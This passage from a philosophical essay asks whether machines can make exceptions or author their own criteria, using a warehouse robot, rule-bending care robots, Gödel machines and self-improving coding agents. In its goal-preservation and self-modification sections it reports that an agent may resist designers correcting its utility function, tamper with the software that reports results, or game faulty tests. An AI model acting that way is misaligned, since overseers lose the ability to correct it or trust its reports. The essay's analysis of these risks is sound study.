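| Gβ, Gα | The options that each standard permits | Leave it, move it |
| C | The options that would show the machine to be defective | Depends on what its manufacturer has promised |

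They assume that if β permits an act, it permits every equivalent act, and that no permitted act is a defect (C ∩ Gβ = ∅). A machine is then *implicitly* ethical in a situation if it meets three conditions:

- ∀x, y ∈ Gα: x ∼β y. All the options that the machine permits are equivalent by the outside standard.
- A ∖ Gα = C. Every option that it doesn't permit would be a malfunction.
- Gα ⊆ Gβ. Everything that it permits is something people permit too.

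It is *explicitly* ethical if it meets these instead:

- ∀x ∈ Gα, ∀y ∈ A: x ∼β y ⇒ y ∈ Gα. If the machine permits an option, it permits every option that people regard as equivalent.
- ∀x ∈ Gβ, ∀y ∈ A: x ∼α y ⇒ y ∈ Gβ. It never treats a permitted option as equivalent to a forbidden one.
- (A ∖ Gβ) ∖ C ≠ ∅. It could do at least one thing that is wrong without being defective.

No machine can be both an implicit and an explicit agent in the same situation. An explicit agent has at least one option that is wrong but not a malfunction. An implicit agent permits every option that isn't a malfunction, and everything it permits is right. If a machine were both, the same option would have to be right and wrong.

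Suppose two robots run the same program. Both permit leaving the crate or moving it, treat these as equivalent, and distinguish them from loading it. One manufacturer guarantees that its robot will never load a hissing crate, so loading one would be a defect and the robot is an implicit agent. The other manufacturer gives no such guarantee, so its robot is an explicit agent. The robots differ only in C, and the second manufacturer could remove that difference by adding the same guarantee to its warranty.

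Dyrkolbotn and colleagues could answer that C is meant to track what we can honestly guarantee. They treat our inability to predict or control a machine as evidence of its autonomy. An informal version of their definition requires both that the best available theory of the machine's behaviour pick out certain acts as ethical and that nobody be able to guarantee the machine will always choose one of them. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner that generally avoids pushing toddlers downstairs, although its maker can't promise that it never will. If it did push one, they think we could ask whether the robot was to blame, whereas with an implicit cleaner we would blame the developers or the parents.

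This answers the point about warranties, but it makes agency depend on how much observers know. Better testing could turn the floor cleaner from an explicit agent into an implicit one without any change to the cleaner. A worker still uses her judgement even if she is so careful that her colleagues could guarantee she will never load a hissing crate. The more useful part of the definition is the sorting of options by what matters about them. A robot that classed the hissing crate with the leaking ones would have an ability that the crate robot lacks, no matter who wrote its program.

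### A robot that bends its rules

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2023) describes a simulated robot that sometimes overrides its own rules. The robot follows an elderly resident around the house to record daily activities, but when the resident goes into the bathroom, they tell it not to follow. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. If the resident stays much longer, the robot can either obey and risk leaving them injured on the floor, or go in and violate their autonomy.

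An "ethical governor", a part of the program that vets each proposed action, handles the dilemma in four steps:

1. It checks the action against three rules. One forbids entering a room after the resident has told the robot to keep out.
2. It scores the action for autonomy, wellbeing and availability. Disobeying an instruction scores −0.7 for autonomy and obeying scores 1. The wellbeing score for staying away falls as the resident remains out of sight, and reaches zero after the average visit plus one standard deviation, which is 15 minutes.
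3. It finds the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which an experienced care practitioner had checked, and retrieves a verdict on the action and the intention behind it.
4. It compares the verdict with the robot's "character", a set of weights that whoever sets up the robot can choose. Here wellbeing had a weight of 9, and autonomy and availability had 3 each. Breaking a rule gets a high score only if the expert opinion and the character both favour it.

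Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only followed the rules and one that added up the three scores. Each step of the simulation represents 30 seconds.

| Case | Rules only | Added scores | Rule-bending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| 20-minute visit | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
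| 10-minute visit, battery nearly empty | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, heads for where it last saw the resident at 9, charges at 36, heads back at 44 | Charges at step 26, heads for where it last saw the resident at 47 |
| 10-minute visit, earlier emergencies | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

The rule-bending robot succeeds most clearly when the resident never comes out. In that case, the robot that adds scores waits more than two hours, and the one with only rules waits for ever. In the 20-minute visit, however, the rule-bending robot intrudes on someone who is well, and Ramanayake and Nallur accept that the other two did better. When the battery was low, the stored cases supported charging from step 13, but the evaluator blocked it until step 26. Ramanayake and Nallur take this as a sign that the robot doesn't bend rules too readily.

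These results come from five runs of one simulated scenario, and the entry at step 82 is hard to reconcile with a visit of only 20 steps. The comparison also favours the governor, because Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-only robot an incomplete set of rules. A programmer could have added "unless the resident has been in there for more than 15 minutes", and that robot would have gone in at about the same time in the case that matters most. The governor's advantage would have to be in cases nobody had written a clause for, and five cases are too few to show how large that advantage is.

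### The same criterion one level up

The governor can break a rule, but in these runs its stored cases, measure of similarity and weights are fixed, and they determine how it does so. Together they form another function from situations to acts, longer and subtler than the one for crates. The criterion that finally determines what the robot does has moved from the rules to the higher-level procedure for overriding them.

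The same would happen if a programmer gave the crate robot the purpose of its exception. A robot with the instruction "prevent injuries to staff" could leave a leaking crate, load the one that drips melted ice and perhaps leave the hissing one. But it would apply that purpose as rigidly as it had applied the leak clause. It would also need a way to tell that a hiss is dangerous. If its past cases recorded only moisture, weight and temperature, it could not distinguish the hissing crate from a safe one.

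Something fixed always determines which exceptions the robot makes, but the same may be true of the worker, so this doesn't show that the robot can never really make an exception. The worker judged the hissing crate by her concern for her colleagues. If we ask why that concern should count, she may mention other things she cares about, but sooner or later she will have no more reasons to give. Wittgenstein described this as reaching bedrock, where his spade turns. Her purposes, too, are a higher-level criterion for when to depart from the rule, and Strawson's regress suggests that she can't have chosen the highest criterion she uses. She also needs no special kind of knowledge to stop at the hiss, and a worker who had never heard of pressurised gas would still be an agent even if she loaded the crate without a second thought.

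The worker can still take more considerations into account than the robot can. Suppose the hissing crate is labelled as oxygen for a hospital that will run out tonight. The worker's exception was only about burns, but she can see that the label matters, and might ring the supplier to ask whether the hiss is normal. A robot whose only purpose was to prevent injuries to staff would leave the crate where it was. Its programmer could add hospitals to the list, but the next crate might contain something else that isn't on it, such as a dog.

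The worker can consider things about a crate that nobody listed for her in advance. This large advantage explains most of the feeling that she exercises judgement while the robot applies a formula, but it looks like a difference of degree. The governor can take account of more than the crate robot can, and an experienced worker more than a recruit. The worker can also let a hard case change what she cares about, which a governor with fixed weights can't do, although some programs do alter their own rules.

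### Responsibility without judgement

In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that a robot could belong to our moral community without any of this judgement. The argument starts from P. F. Strawson's view that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of practices such as blame, resentment and gratitude. On this view, we can find out what responsibility requires by looking at what these practices respond to.

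According to Gogoshin, praise and blame respond to behaviour. We can't observe other people's motives, and we seldom ask why somebody did the right thing. When we ask about a wrong, we often get a rationalisation made up afterwards. Blame also works mainly on behaviour. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to see the end of a match, his friend's resentment gives him an unpleasant reason not to do it again, separate from what made breaking the promise wrong. Gogoshin compares this to programming one another, but only in a weak sense, since people can still change course.

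If our practices require only that people reliably conform to moral norms, the capacity to do so is enough for responsibility. A robot with this capacity would be a responsible member of the community, even if its designers had supplied every norm. Hunyadi's objection that such a machine is only the "executor" of its principles would then be true but irrelevant, because many people are also only executors of theirs. Gogoshin accepts that these robots would lack moral autonomy, since they couldn't give themselves the moral law. They also couldn't feel guilty or be forgiven, so society would need other arrangements for the people they harmed.

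Blame seems more sensitive to what goes on inside people than Gogoshin allows. In Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, ratings of responsibility fell sharply when a drug had bypassed somebody's reasoning, even though he did the same thing. Gogoshin could reply that participants were told about the drug, and that we seldom have such facts in real life. But we often ask for them. We blame a worker less for loading the hissing crate if her ear protectors blocked the noise than if she heard it and didn't care.

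Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible. A burglar with a forty-year career would then be less responsible than a well-made robot, and less responsible than he was after his first burglary. It seems more plausible that he has the capacity and doesn't use it.

The hissing crate is a problem for Gogoshin too. People expect a warehouse worker not to load it, even though nobody has told her so, and many of our moral expectations are similarly unstated. A robot that followed every rule in its program would still fail to meet them. Gogoshin leaves it to others to find out whether engineers can codify moral norms or build machines that learn them. If the expectations include cases that nobody has foreseen, a robot could meet them reliably only if it had something that functioned like the worker's judgement. We could instead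 expect less of robots, as we do of new recruits, but somebody usually supervises a recruit on her first morning.

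## Programs that change their own rules

The record-keeping robot found that leaks predicted damage and added the leak clause to its own program. No programmer wrote this clause, and perhaps none ever thought about leaks. This is a problem for premise 3 of the argument from authorship, that someone else authored the robot's criteria.

It isn't hard to make a program that changes itself. A computer normally keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, coded as numbers, so an instruction that writes a number into memory can write it over another instruction. Simplified, the robot's memory might look like this:

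| Memory cell | In the first week | After a month of damage records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the crate is not yet due, wait | If the crate leaks, leave it |
| 2 | Load the crate | If the crate is not yet due, wait |
| 3 | Empty | Load the crate |
| 50 | If more than a fifth of the crates with some recorded feature arrive damaged, insert a clause to leave such crates | No change |

Modern computers often stop a running program from overwriting its own instructions, mainly for security. But the program can get the same result by editing a file it will run later or changing a number its instructions look up.

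Cells 1 to 3 contain decision criteria, since they determine what happens to a crate. Cell 50 contains an update rule, the procedure by which a system changes its own decision criteria. The programmer wrote the update rule, but the leak clause also depends on which crates arrived damaged. With different cargo, the same rule would have produced a clause about crates with dented corners. So a defender of premise 3 cannot conclude that the programmer indirectly wrote the leak clause just because she wrote the update rule.

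### Turing's puzzle about learning machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, asked how a machine that learns can change its own rules. A machine's rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, including any changes it undergoes, and rules as complete as that never change. Turing accepted this, but replied that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious and have "only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws every year under a procedure that stays the same.

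The robot's complete rule is to obey cells 1 to 3 and edit them as cell 50 directs, and this rule was the same before and after the leak clause. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats ordinary learning algorithms the same way. It defines a policy as a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. A learning program may respond differently to the same situation on Monday and on Friday because its history has changed, but it is still following a single policy.

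We can therefore describe any self-modifying program as following one fixed rule. This doesn't show that the robot failed to change its criteria, because the same may be true of the worker. Even simple programs can change a rule, though. A phone keyboard changes its rule for choosing words when it learns to suggest its owner's surname, and nobody thinks this makes it an agent.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders nevertheless made rule change a condition of agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their account, an agent interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and is adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer takes into account. A learning program looks adaptable to someone who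 sees only its behaviour, but Floridi and Sanders say it isn't adaptable at the level of someone who reads the code and can see that it just follows rules.

So the record-keeping robot could be an agent to the warehouse staff but not to its programmer. Floridi and Sanders accept this kind of result. They also think an artificial agent can be morally accountable for a good or bad outcome, as its source, without being responsible for it.

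Frances Grodzinsky, Keith Miller and Marty Wolf replied in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) that the designer's view matters too much to set aside. They imagine a table that determines what a program does in each state. They hold that a program that can't alter the table isn't a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They argue that the designer of a program that can alter every entry still has a strong moral responsibility for its behaviour, even though such a program might meet all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

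They seem right that the designer is responsible, since she chose to release a program that could change in ways she hadn't tested. But her responsibility doesn't settle whether the program is an agent, just as Ted's responsibility for a dog he had trained to attack wouldn't settle whether the dog is one.

### A level that stays fixed

Perhaps no program can alter every entry in its table. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that some level always stays fixed. He imagines a version of chess in which a player may change the rules on her turn instead of moving a piece. Even if the rules for changing rules could also be changed, the players would still rely on some conventions that no move could change, such as taking turns. Hofstadter calls these conventions the "inviolate level".

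The warehouse robot could have another instruction, in cell 90, that lowers the threshold in cell 50 from a fifth to a tenth whenever customers complain. Cell 90 would then be the fixed part. The programmer could also let cell 50 edit itself, leaving no instruction fixed, but the circuits that read and carry out the instructions would still work as before.

Hofstadter thinks that people have an inviolate level too. Our thoughts can revise other thoughts, including thoughts about how to think, but they can't redesign the neurons that make thinking possible. The separation isn't complete, since learning alters the connections between neurons, and past activity affects how easily those connections change later. But all this happens through chemistry that nobody's thoughts can alter. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) similarly argue in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* that living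 things don't create all their processes from within, because they don't create the electrical and gravitational forces that drive those processes.

If having a fixed level ruled out agency, it would therefore rule out the worker's as well as the robot's. But a fixed mechanism is different from a fixed standard. The robot's circuits are a mechanism, and they would carry out a rule to load leaking crates just as well as a rule to leave them. Cell 50 contains a standard, which is to avoid damage. Hofstadter's argument shows that every system has some mechanism it can't change, but not that every system has a standard it can't change.

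A system that revises its standards for a reason must use some standard to do so, as Strawson's regress implies, but it can use different standards at different times. A person might use her concern for fairness to revise her idea of loyalty, and years later use her new idea of loyalty to revise her concern for fairness. By replacing her standards one by one in this way, she could end up with none of those she began with. But some human standards, such as the dislike of pain, are probably close to fixed, because people can't decide to give them up.

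### Finding values and goals in one's own behaviour

Campolo's essay *Free Agents* describes a robot that changes its rules because they conflict with its beliefs about value. Its programmers give it rules for acting, such as ducking when an object flies at its head. They also give it rules for forming beliefs, including a deliberately silly one. Once the robot has seen yellow, it must believe that yellow is the most important colour.

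At first these beliefs have no effect on what the robot does. But the robot also has a mechanism that compares its actions with its beliefs about value.

1. It detects an action that conflicts with a belief about value, though it misses many such conflicts.
2. It stores a different action that fits the belief better.
3. When the same situation comes up again, it makes the robot take the stored action.
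4. It then overwrites the original rule, so that the new action becomes the robot's normal response.

After many bad fashion choices, the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones for New Year's Eve. The whole process is automatic, but the robot now acts on what it believes to be valuable instead of on its original rules. In the warehouse, a robot that believed injuries were bad could likewise replace its instruction to load every crate. This is closer to what the worker did than counting damaged cargo is, because she too changed a rule that conflicted with something she valued.

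The programmers still chose the robot's values. Campolo therefore proposes to replace the silly rule with reasoning that the robot learns for itself. The designer of such a "free agent" would choose its first ranking of possible states of the world. The agent would then learn to reason, much as it learns to move about, and use its reasoning to revise the ranking. Campolo admits that an agent might never learn to reason if its surroundings were so simple that reasoning brought no advantage. It would then keep its first ranking.

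A reader of the essay objects that the agent would need some idea of where to find valid evidence about value. Moral philosophers tend to treat their intuitions about particular cases as evidence, even if unreliable. If the designer tells the agent what counts as evidence, she has supplied another standard. Otherwise, the agent may revise its values as arbitrarily as the first robot came to admire yellow. But people face the same difficulty, since they also learn from others what counts as a good objection. If this kind of learned reasoning is possible, Campolo's design narrows the gap between robot and worker. Campolo describes the properties a free agent should have but doesn't give a program for one.

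Botelho and colleagues begin with a robot that has no values. It welds panels to car doors and then fits the doors to cars, but only because its program lists these steps in order. Their algorithms let the robot observe its own behaviour and find goals that would explain it. It works out that it behaves *as if* it wanted doors with welded panels on cars. It also learns what each action requires and achieves, and that it must weld a panel before fitting the door because it can't weld it afterwards.

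The robot can then explain its own actions. Picking up the torch matters because it makes welding possible, whereas the car's paint is irrelevant to the robot's goals. A broken welding station now has a negative meaning for the robot. Botelho and colleagues call these meanings "cold" because the robot has information about what matters to its goals but has no feelings about it.

So far the goals only describe what the robot does. In the final step the robot adopts them, meaning it shapes its later behaviour to achieve them. Botelho and colleagues built an agent that did this with a planning algorithm. If someone moved the welding torch, a robot that only followed its list of steps would reach for the old place and weld nothing, while one that had adopted the goal could plan a way to the new place.

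The goals the robot discovers will usually be those its engineers had when they wrote the list. That isn't a problem in itself, since the recruit also took her rule from her manager. But she thought about the rule before accepting it, whereas the robot adopts whatever goal best explains its past behaviour. Somebody who rereads her diary might discover that she has been living as if her main aim were to impress her sister. She might adopt that aim, but she is more likely to be appalled and try to change. Botelho's robot could do the same only if it had a standard for rejecting the goals it discovers.

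### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves.

The machine starts with a program for its task and another program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function *u*. The proof searcher generates possible new programs together with possible proofs that switching to them would be an improvement. It looks for a proof of the following statement about some moment *t* in the near future:

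*u*(switch to the new program at *t*) > *u*(keep the present program at *t*)

If the proof searcher finds such a proof before time *t*, the machine hands control to the new program, which can overwrite all the software, including the searcher itself.

Schmidhuber's machine can adopt the first rewrite it proves to be better, because the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for another. The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the present program. That program would go on searching, so its value already includes any better rewrite it would find later. The comparison also covers every change the new program will later make to itself, so the machine doesn't need a second program to evaluate its decisions and a third to evaluate the second.

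The machine doesn't have to work out every detail to prove that a change is worth making. In Schmidhuber's example, it is eight in the evening, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that it will do better if it changes its plans and leaves now.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself in this way at practical tasks. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful improvements because it cannot prove that they would help. A more ordinary difficulty is that some benefits have to be tested rather than proved. For instance, whether a new tool helps a program that writes software depends on how the program happens to use it.

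Schmidhuber claims that his machine contains "no unmodifiable software at all". This doesn't contradict Hofstadter, because the hardware stays fixed. The machine may replace even its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. If the function counts safely loaded crates, the machine might adopt a faster way of counting them. It would be unlikely to adopt a function that counts something else, unless the change led to more safely loaded crates. So the machine can replace every line of its code and still follow its original standard.

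Somebody else supplies that original standard. *2006* (2007), a short account of AI's history and prospects, describes it as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". In *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which matches self-improving language models to Schmidhuber's design, the axioms and utility function come from outside as data the program can read but not change.

A Gödel machine may also use its ability to modify itself to remove that ability. Schmidhuber notes that in some dull surroundings the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This drastic change to its own rules would leave it as simple as the crate robot.

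### Three agents that could change their goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Everitt and colleagues stated this argument mathematically to find out when it fails. They suppose that an agent can replace its utility function at any step, and compare three ways it might calculate the value of an action.

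In the formulas below, *uₜ* is the agent's utility function at step *t*, when it makes the choice, and *hₖ* is what has happened in the world by step *k*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later results less weight, and the sums run over every step from *t* onwards. E is an expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. E_same is the expected value if the agent kept choosing as it does now, while E_real is the expected value given how it would actually choose after a change.

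| Agent | Value of an action at step *t* |
|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *uₖ₊₁*(*hₖ*)] |
| Ignorant | E_same[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *uₜ*(*hₖ*)] |
| Realistic | E_real[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *uₜ*(*hₖ*)] |

The hedonistic agent evaluates each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents evaluate the whole future with their current utility function, but only the realistic agent predicts that changing that function would change its behaviour.

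Suppose a warehouse robot's present goal gives one point for every crate that it loads safely. If it keeps this goal, it will load 10 crates safely today. It could instead switch to a function that gives a total score of 100 whatever happens, and then it would have no reason to load anything and would stop. The numbers are only an illustration, because Everitt and colleagues restrict the score at each step to between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the agents would compare the options like this:

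| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic robot rewrites its goal because it counts the 100 points that its future self would award. The ignorant robot expects to load 10 crates either way, so it might rewrite the goal by accident and load none. The realistic robot predicts that it would stop loading, and it judges this by its present goal, which gives no points for an idle day. The points that the new function would award don't matter to this decision, because the robot is trying to get crates loaded, not to get a high score from whatever function it has.

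Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent starts by choosing optimally, any later policy it gives itself will choose equally well by its original utility function. It can still change its code, for instance to run faster, but not in ways that make it do worse by that function. The proof assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. It also doesn't rule out cheating by other means. A realistic chess program would keep its goal of winning, but it might tamper with the software that reports who has won.

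### Self-modification as a test of agency

The ability to rewrite its own goals seems a poor test of whether a machine is an agent in its own right, though Totschnig's condition for the stronger kind of autonomy does rule out a predetermined goal that can't change. If we tested the warehouse robots by whether they rewrote their goals, the realistic robot would fail and the hedonistic one would pass, even though it would have nothing left to do after the rewrite.

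Suppose someone offered the worker a pill that would make her perfectly content and indifferent to whether her colleagues got burned. She would probably refuse, even if she accepted that it would make her happier, because she doesn't want her colleagues to get hurt and the pill would make her careless with leaking crates. Nobody would conclude from her refusal that her concern for them was not her own. A goal that stays the same may be one that the agent has good reason, by its own standards, to keep.

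A defender of the test could require only the *ability* to change a goal. The realistic robot has that ability, since the only thing stopping it is its judgment that the change would be bad. It is also unclear how Mele's idea of a compelled attitude applies here. If the robot's goal counts as compelled because the robot will never choose to shed it, then the worker's concern might be compelled too, provided that no argument or bribe would ever persuade her to take the pill.

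However, people sometimes change their ends, as the mercenary did when he became a peace activist. The realistic robot would do so only if its original goal favoured the change. One explanation is that people don't have a single utility function that settles in advance how much everything matters. The mercenary cared about suffering before he knew how much weight to give it, and his experience of killing helped him decide. A realistic agent's utility function ranks every possible future from the start, so experience can teach the agent which future will happen but not which would be best.

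Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to machines that maximise a complete utility function. A machine might not work like that, so the theorem doesn't refute Totschnig's suggestion that a machine might one day change its final goal. It does show that greater intelligence alone wouldn't make a realistic agent change its goal. If anything, an agent that understood the consequences better would refuse to change its goal more reliably.

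Everitt and colleagues give practical reasons to worry about this. If designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted its function to change as it learned more about what people value, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. The recruit would also resist some attempts to change her values, but she might let her manager persuade her that she had been wrong.

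### Programs that rewrite their own code

Programmers have recently built systems that change much more of their own code than the record-keeping robot does. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced Schmidhuber's demand for proof with experiments. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. In each round, the system chooses a version of the agent from an archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. That version examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement to its code and implements it. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

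The agents gave themselves better tools for editing files, such as one that replaces a particular piece of text instead of the whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Because the archive keeps weaker versions, a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better agent later. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

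In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and their colleagues describe a system that changes a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model reads a passage and writes study material about it, such as a list of its implications. A training program adjusts the model's parameters using this material, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers reward the model for material that led to better answers, so it learns to write better material.

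Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, noticed that people had still written the procedure that generated instructions on what each agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine should improve. If another program improved that procedure, people would have to write that program's procedure too. They therefore put the code that performs a task and the code that makes improvements into one program, which can edit both. Its initial instruction for making improvements was to modify any part of the code. Later versions added a memory for what they had learned and a way to track their own performance.

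| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Researchers' measures and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and its instructions to the language model | The language model, the archive, the way of choosing parents and the procedure for proposing improvements | Software repairs on the SWE-bench test: 20.0% to 50.0%. Tasks in several programming languages on the Polyglot test: 14.2% to 30.7% |
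| Self-adapting language models | The model's parameters, through study material that it writes | The training procedure and the way of rewarding material | Correct answers about a passage: 33.5% after training on the passage alone, 47.0% with the model's own material |
| Hyperagents | The code for tasks and the code for making improvements | The language models, the tasks, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the way of choosing parents | Polyglot: 8.4% to 26.7%. Predicting which research papers conferences accepted: 0% to 71%. Designing rewards for a simulated robot: score of 0.060 to 0.372 |

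Part of the rise from 0 to 71 per cent came from learning to give answers in the required form. The first hyperagent scored nothing because it didn't do this. Hyperagents also did better than a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the same tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

There is better evidence that changing the improvement procedure helped. When the researchers let hyperagents change everything except that procedure, the typical result was 0 per cent on the research papers and 0.213 on the robot task. When the Darwin Gödel Machine had to use its original agent to make every change, it improved at first, but then its progress slowed. These programs seem to have become better at changing themselves.

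Other programmers have varied the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole branches of the family tree; Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task; and Gödel Agent, which can alter its own code as it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls Hyperagents and Gödel Agent "fully open-ended" because both can edit the procedure by which they improve. That is an exaggeration for Hyperagents, at least so far. Zhang and colleagues say their results come from a limited set of tasks with fixed methods of evaluation, and don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

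### Who chose the measure of success

Nobody wrote the best agent's code line by line, and its makers could not have predicted what it would contain. Premise 3 is therefore false of much of what determines how these systems work. But in every case researchers chose the measure of success. The Darwin Gödel Machine found that replacing a piece of text was better than replacing a file, but "better" meant that the agent would complete more programming tasks, and the system did not evaluate whether those tasks were worth completing.

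The worker didn't choose to mind burns either, so she and these systems both have standards that came from elsewhere. But she can criticise a measure that someone gives her. If the manager scored her by crates loaded per hour, she would soon see that the score rewarded her for loading leaking ones, and she might tell him so. If some tests in a programming benchmark rejected correct answers, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour whichever agents satisfied the faulty tests, because it has no other standard by which to judge the tests.

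This difference is important, but it is a difference in what the systems can do, and who wrote their criteria doesn't explain it. A program with several standards might use one to criticise another, as the worker does. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues have already let hyperagents change how the system chooses parents, and they say a fully self-referential system should be able to change its evaluation as well. If a system did change its evaluation, we would want to know whether it had found a fault in the old measure or, like the hedonistic robot, only an easier way to get a high score.

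Designers may decide not to let a system revise all of its own standards. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper warns that if a benchmark omits something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse with each generation. One option it mentions is a part that the system can't modify, which would evaluate the rest and be able to halt it. Such a system would be unable to revise some of its standards because its designers were cautious, even if it had the capacity to revise them well.

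## AI systems whose criteria are learned in training

The crate robot's programmer could point to the line of code that makes it leave leaking crates, but nobody could point to such a line in a language model. Suppose the warehouse hands its loading schedule to an agent built on a language model. The agent reads and writes text, and can also send messages and change files. A driver reports that a crate is hissing, and the agent takes it off the afternoon lorry, although neither the manager nor the company that made the model mentioned hissing crates. According to premise 3 of the argument from authorship, someone else authored the machine's criteria, but in this case it is hard to say who.

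### From text prediction to instructions

A language model begins as a neural network with billions of parameters. As van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) explain in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, it first learns to predict how a text continues. In their example, a model might give "an animal" a 90 per cent chance of following "A cat is", and "cute" a 10 per cent chance. If the model gave probability *p* to the continuation that came next, the training program counts −ln *p* as its error. The error is about 2.3 if the text continued with "cute" and 0.1 if it continued with "an animal". The program then adjusts the parameters to reduce such errors.

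Engineers choose this objective and the texts. The texts include safety manuals, novels and angry letters, and hardly any of the people who wrote them meant to give a machine a rule. The model can learn from these texts that hissing containers are dangerous and that people dislike seeing their colleagues hurt. But it also learns how a reckless foreman talks and will continue his speech as readily as a safety manual, so it doesn't yet have a settled criterion for what to do with a crate.

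Developers use feedback to narrow down how a language model responds. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The training program then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters make their own judgments about particular answers, usually under the developer's guidelines, but the reward model also scores answers that no rater has seen.

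An AI model can do much of the rating instead. In Constitutional AI, which the company Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write down principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. This looks more like the programmer's leak clause, because somebody has put the criterion into words. But the robot executes its clause exactly as written, whereas a written principle changes a language model only through many judgements about examples and many small adjustments to its parameters.

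Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Finally, the business that deploys the model gives it standing instructions, and a user adds a request. Both can change what the model does without changing its parameters. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil imagine a model that has learned nothing about multiplication but can multiply after it is given an instruction to add one number to itself repeatedly.

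| Stage | What people supply | What nobody writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | The objective and the texts | The patterns that the network finds |
| Human or AI feedback | Comparisons, guidelines or principles | How the scores extend to new answers |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | The tasks and the tests of success | The methods that succeed |
| Instructions | A role, some limits and a request | What to do in cases that the instructions don't cover |

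How the agent treats the hissing crate may depend on every row of this table. If premise 3 means that a particular person wrote the criterion, it is false of this agent. But it doesn't follow that the agent wrote it. Thousands of walkers can wear a path across a field without any person, or the field itself, designing it.

### The reward and what the model learns

A trained model's goal may differ from what its developers rewarded. A reward is a number that the training program uses to change the model's parameters, and a model in ordinary use may never receive one. Training leaves the model with a disposition to act in certain ways, and several dispositions can earn the same reward.

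Suppose developers train a robot by giving it a point whenever it leaves a leaking crate or loads a dry one. By chance, every leaking crate in training has a blue label and every dry one has a white label. A robot that avoids blue labels therefore gets full marks, just like one that avoids leaks. The robot can learn the wrong criterion even though the developers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and the difference appears only when it loads a leaking crate with a white label.

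The standard can also be wrong from the start. If raters prefer flattering answers, a model may learn to flatter even if its developers wanted honesty. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, recall a change that was apparently meant to make ChatGPT more agreeable and supportive. The change made it sycophantic and less useful, and OpenAI withdrew that version.

A trained model's dispositions can differ from the reward used to train it, which complicates Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about engineered histories. They treated a robot's reward function as a built-in pro-attitude that it cannot shed. If a trained model no longer receives the reward, it must have learned the attitude that guides it. Its developers caused that attitude, but they may not have chosen it or even know what it is. The model might still be unable to shed it, so the argument could still hold, but it would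 depend on what the model can now change rather than on its history.

### Measuring a model's preferences

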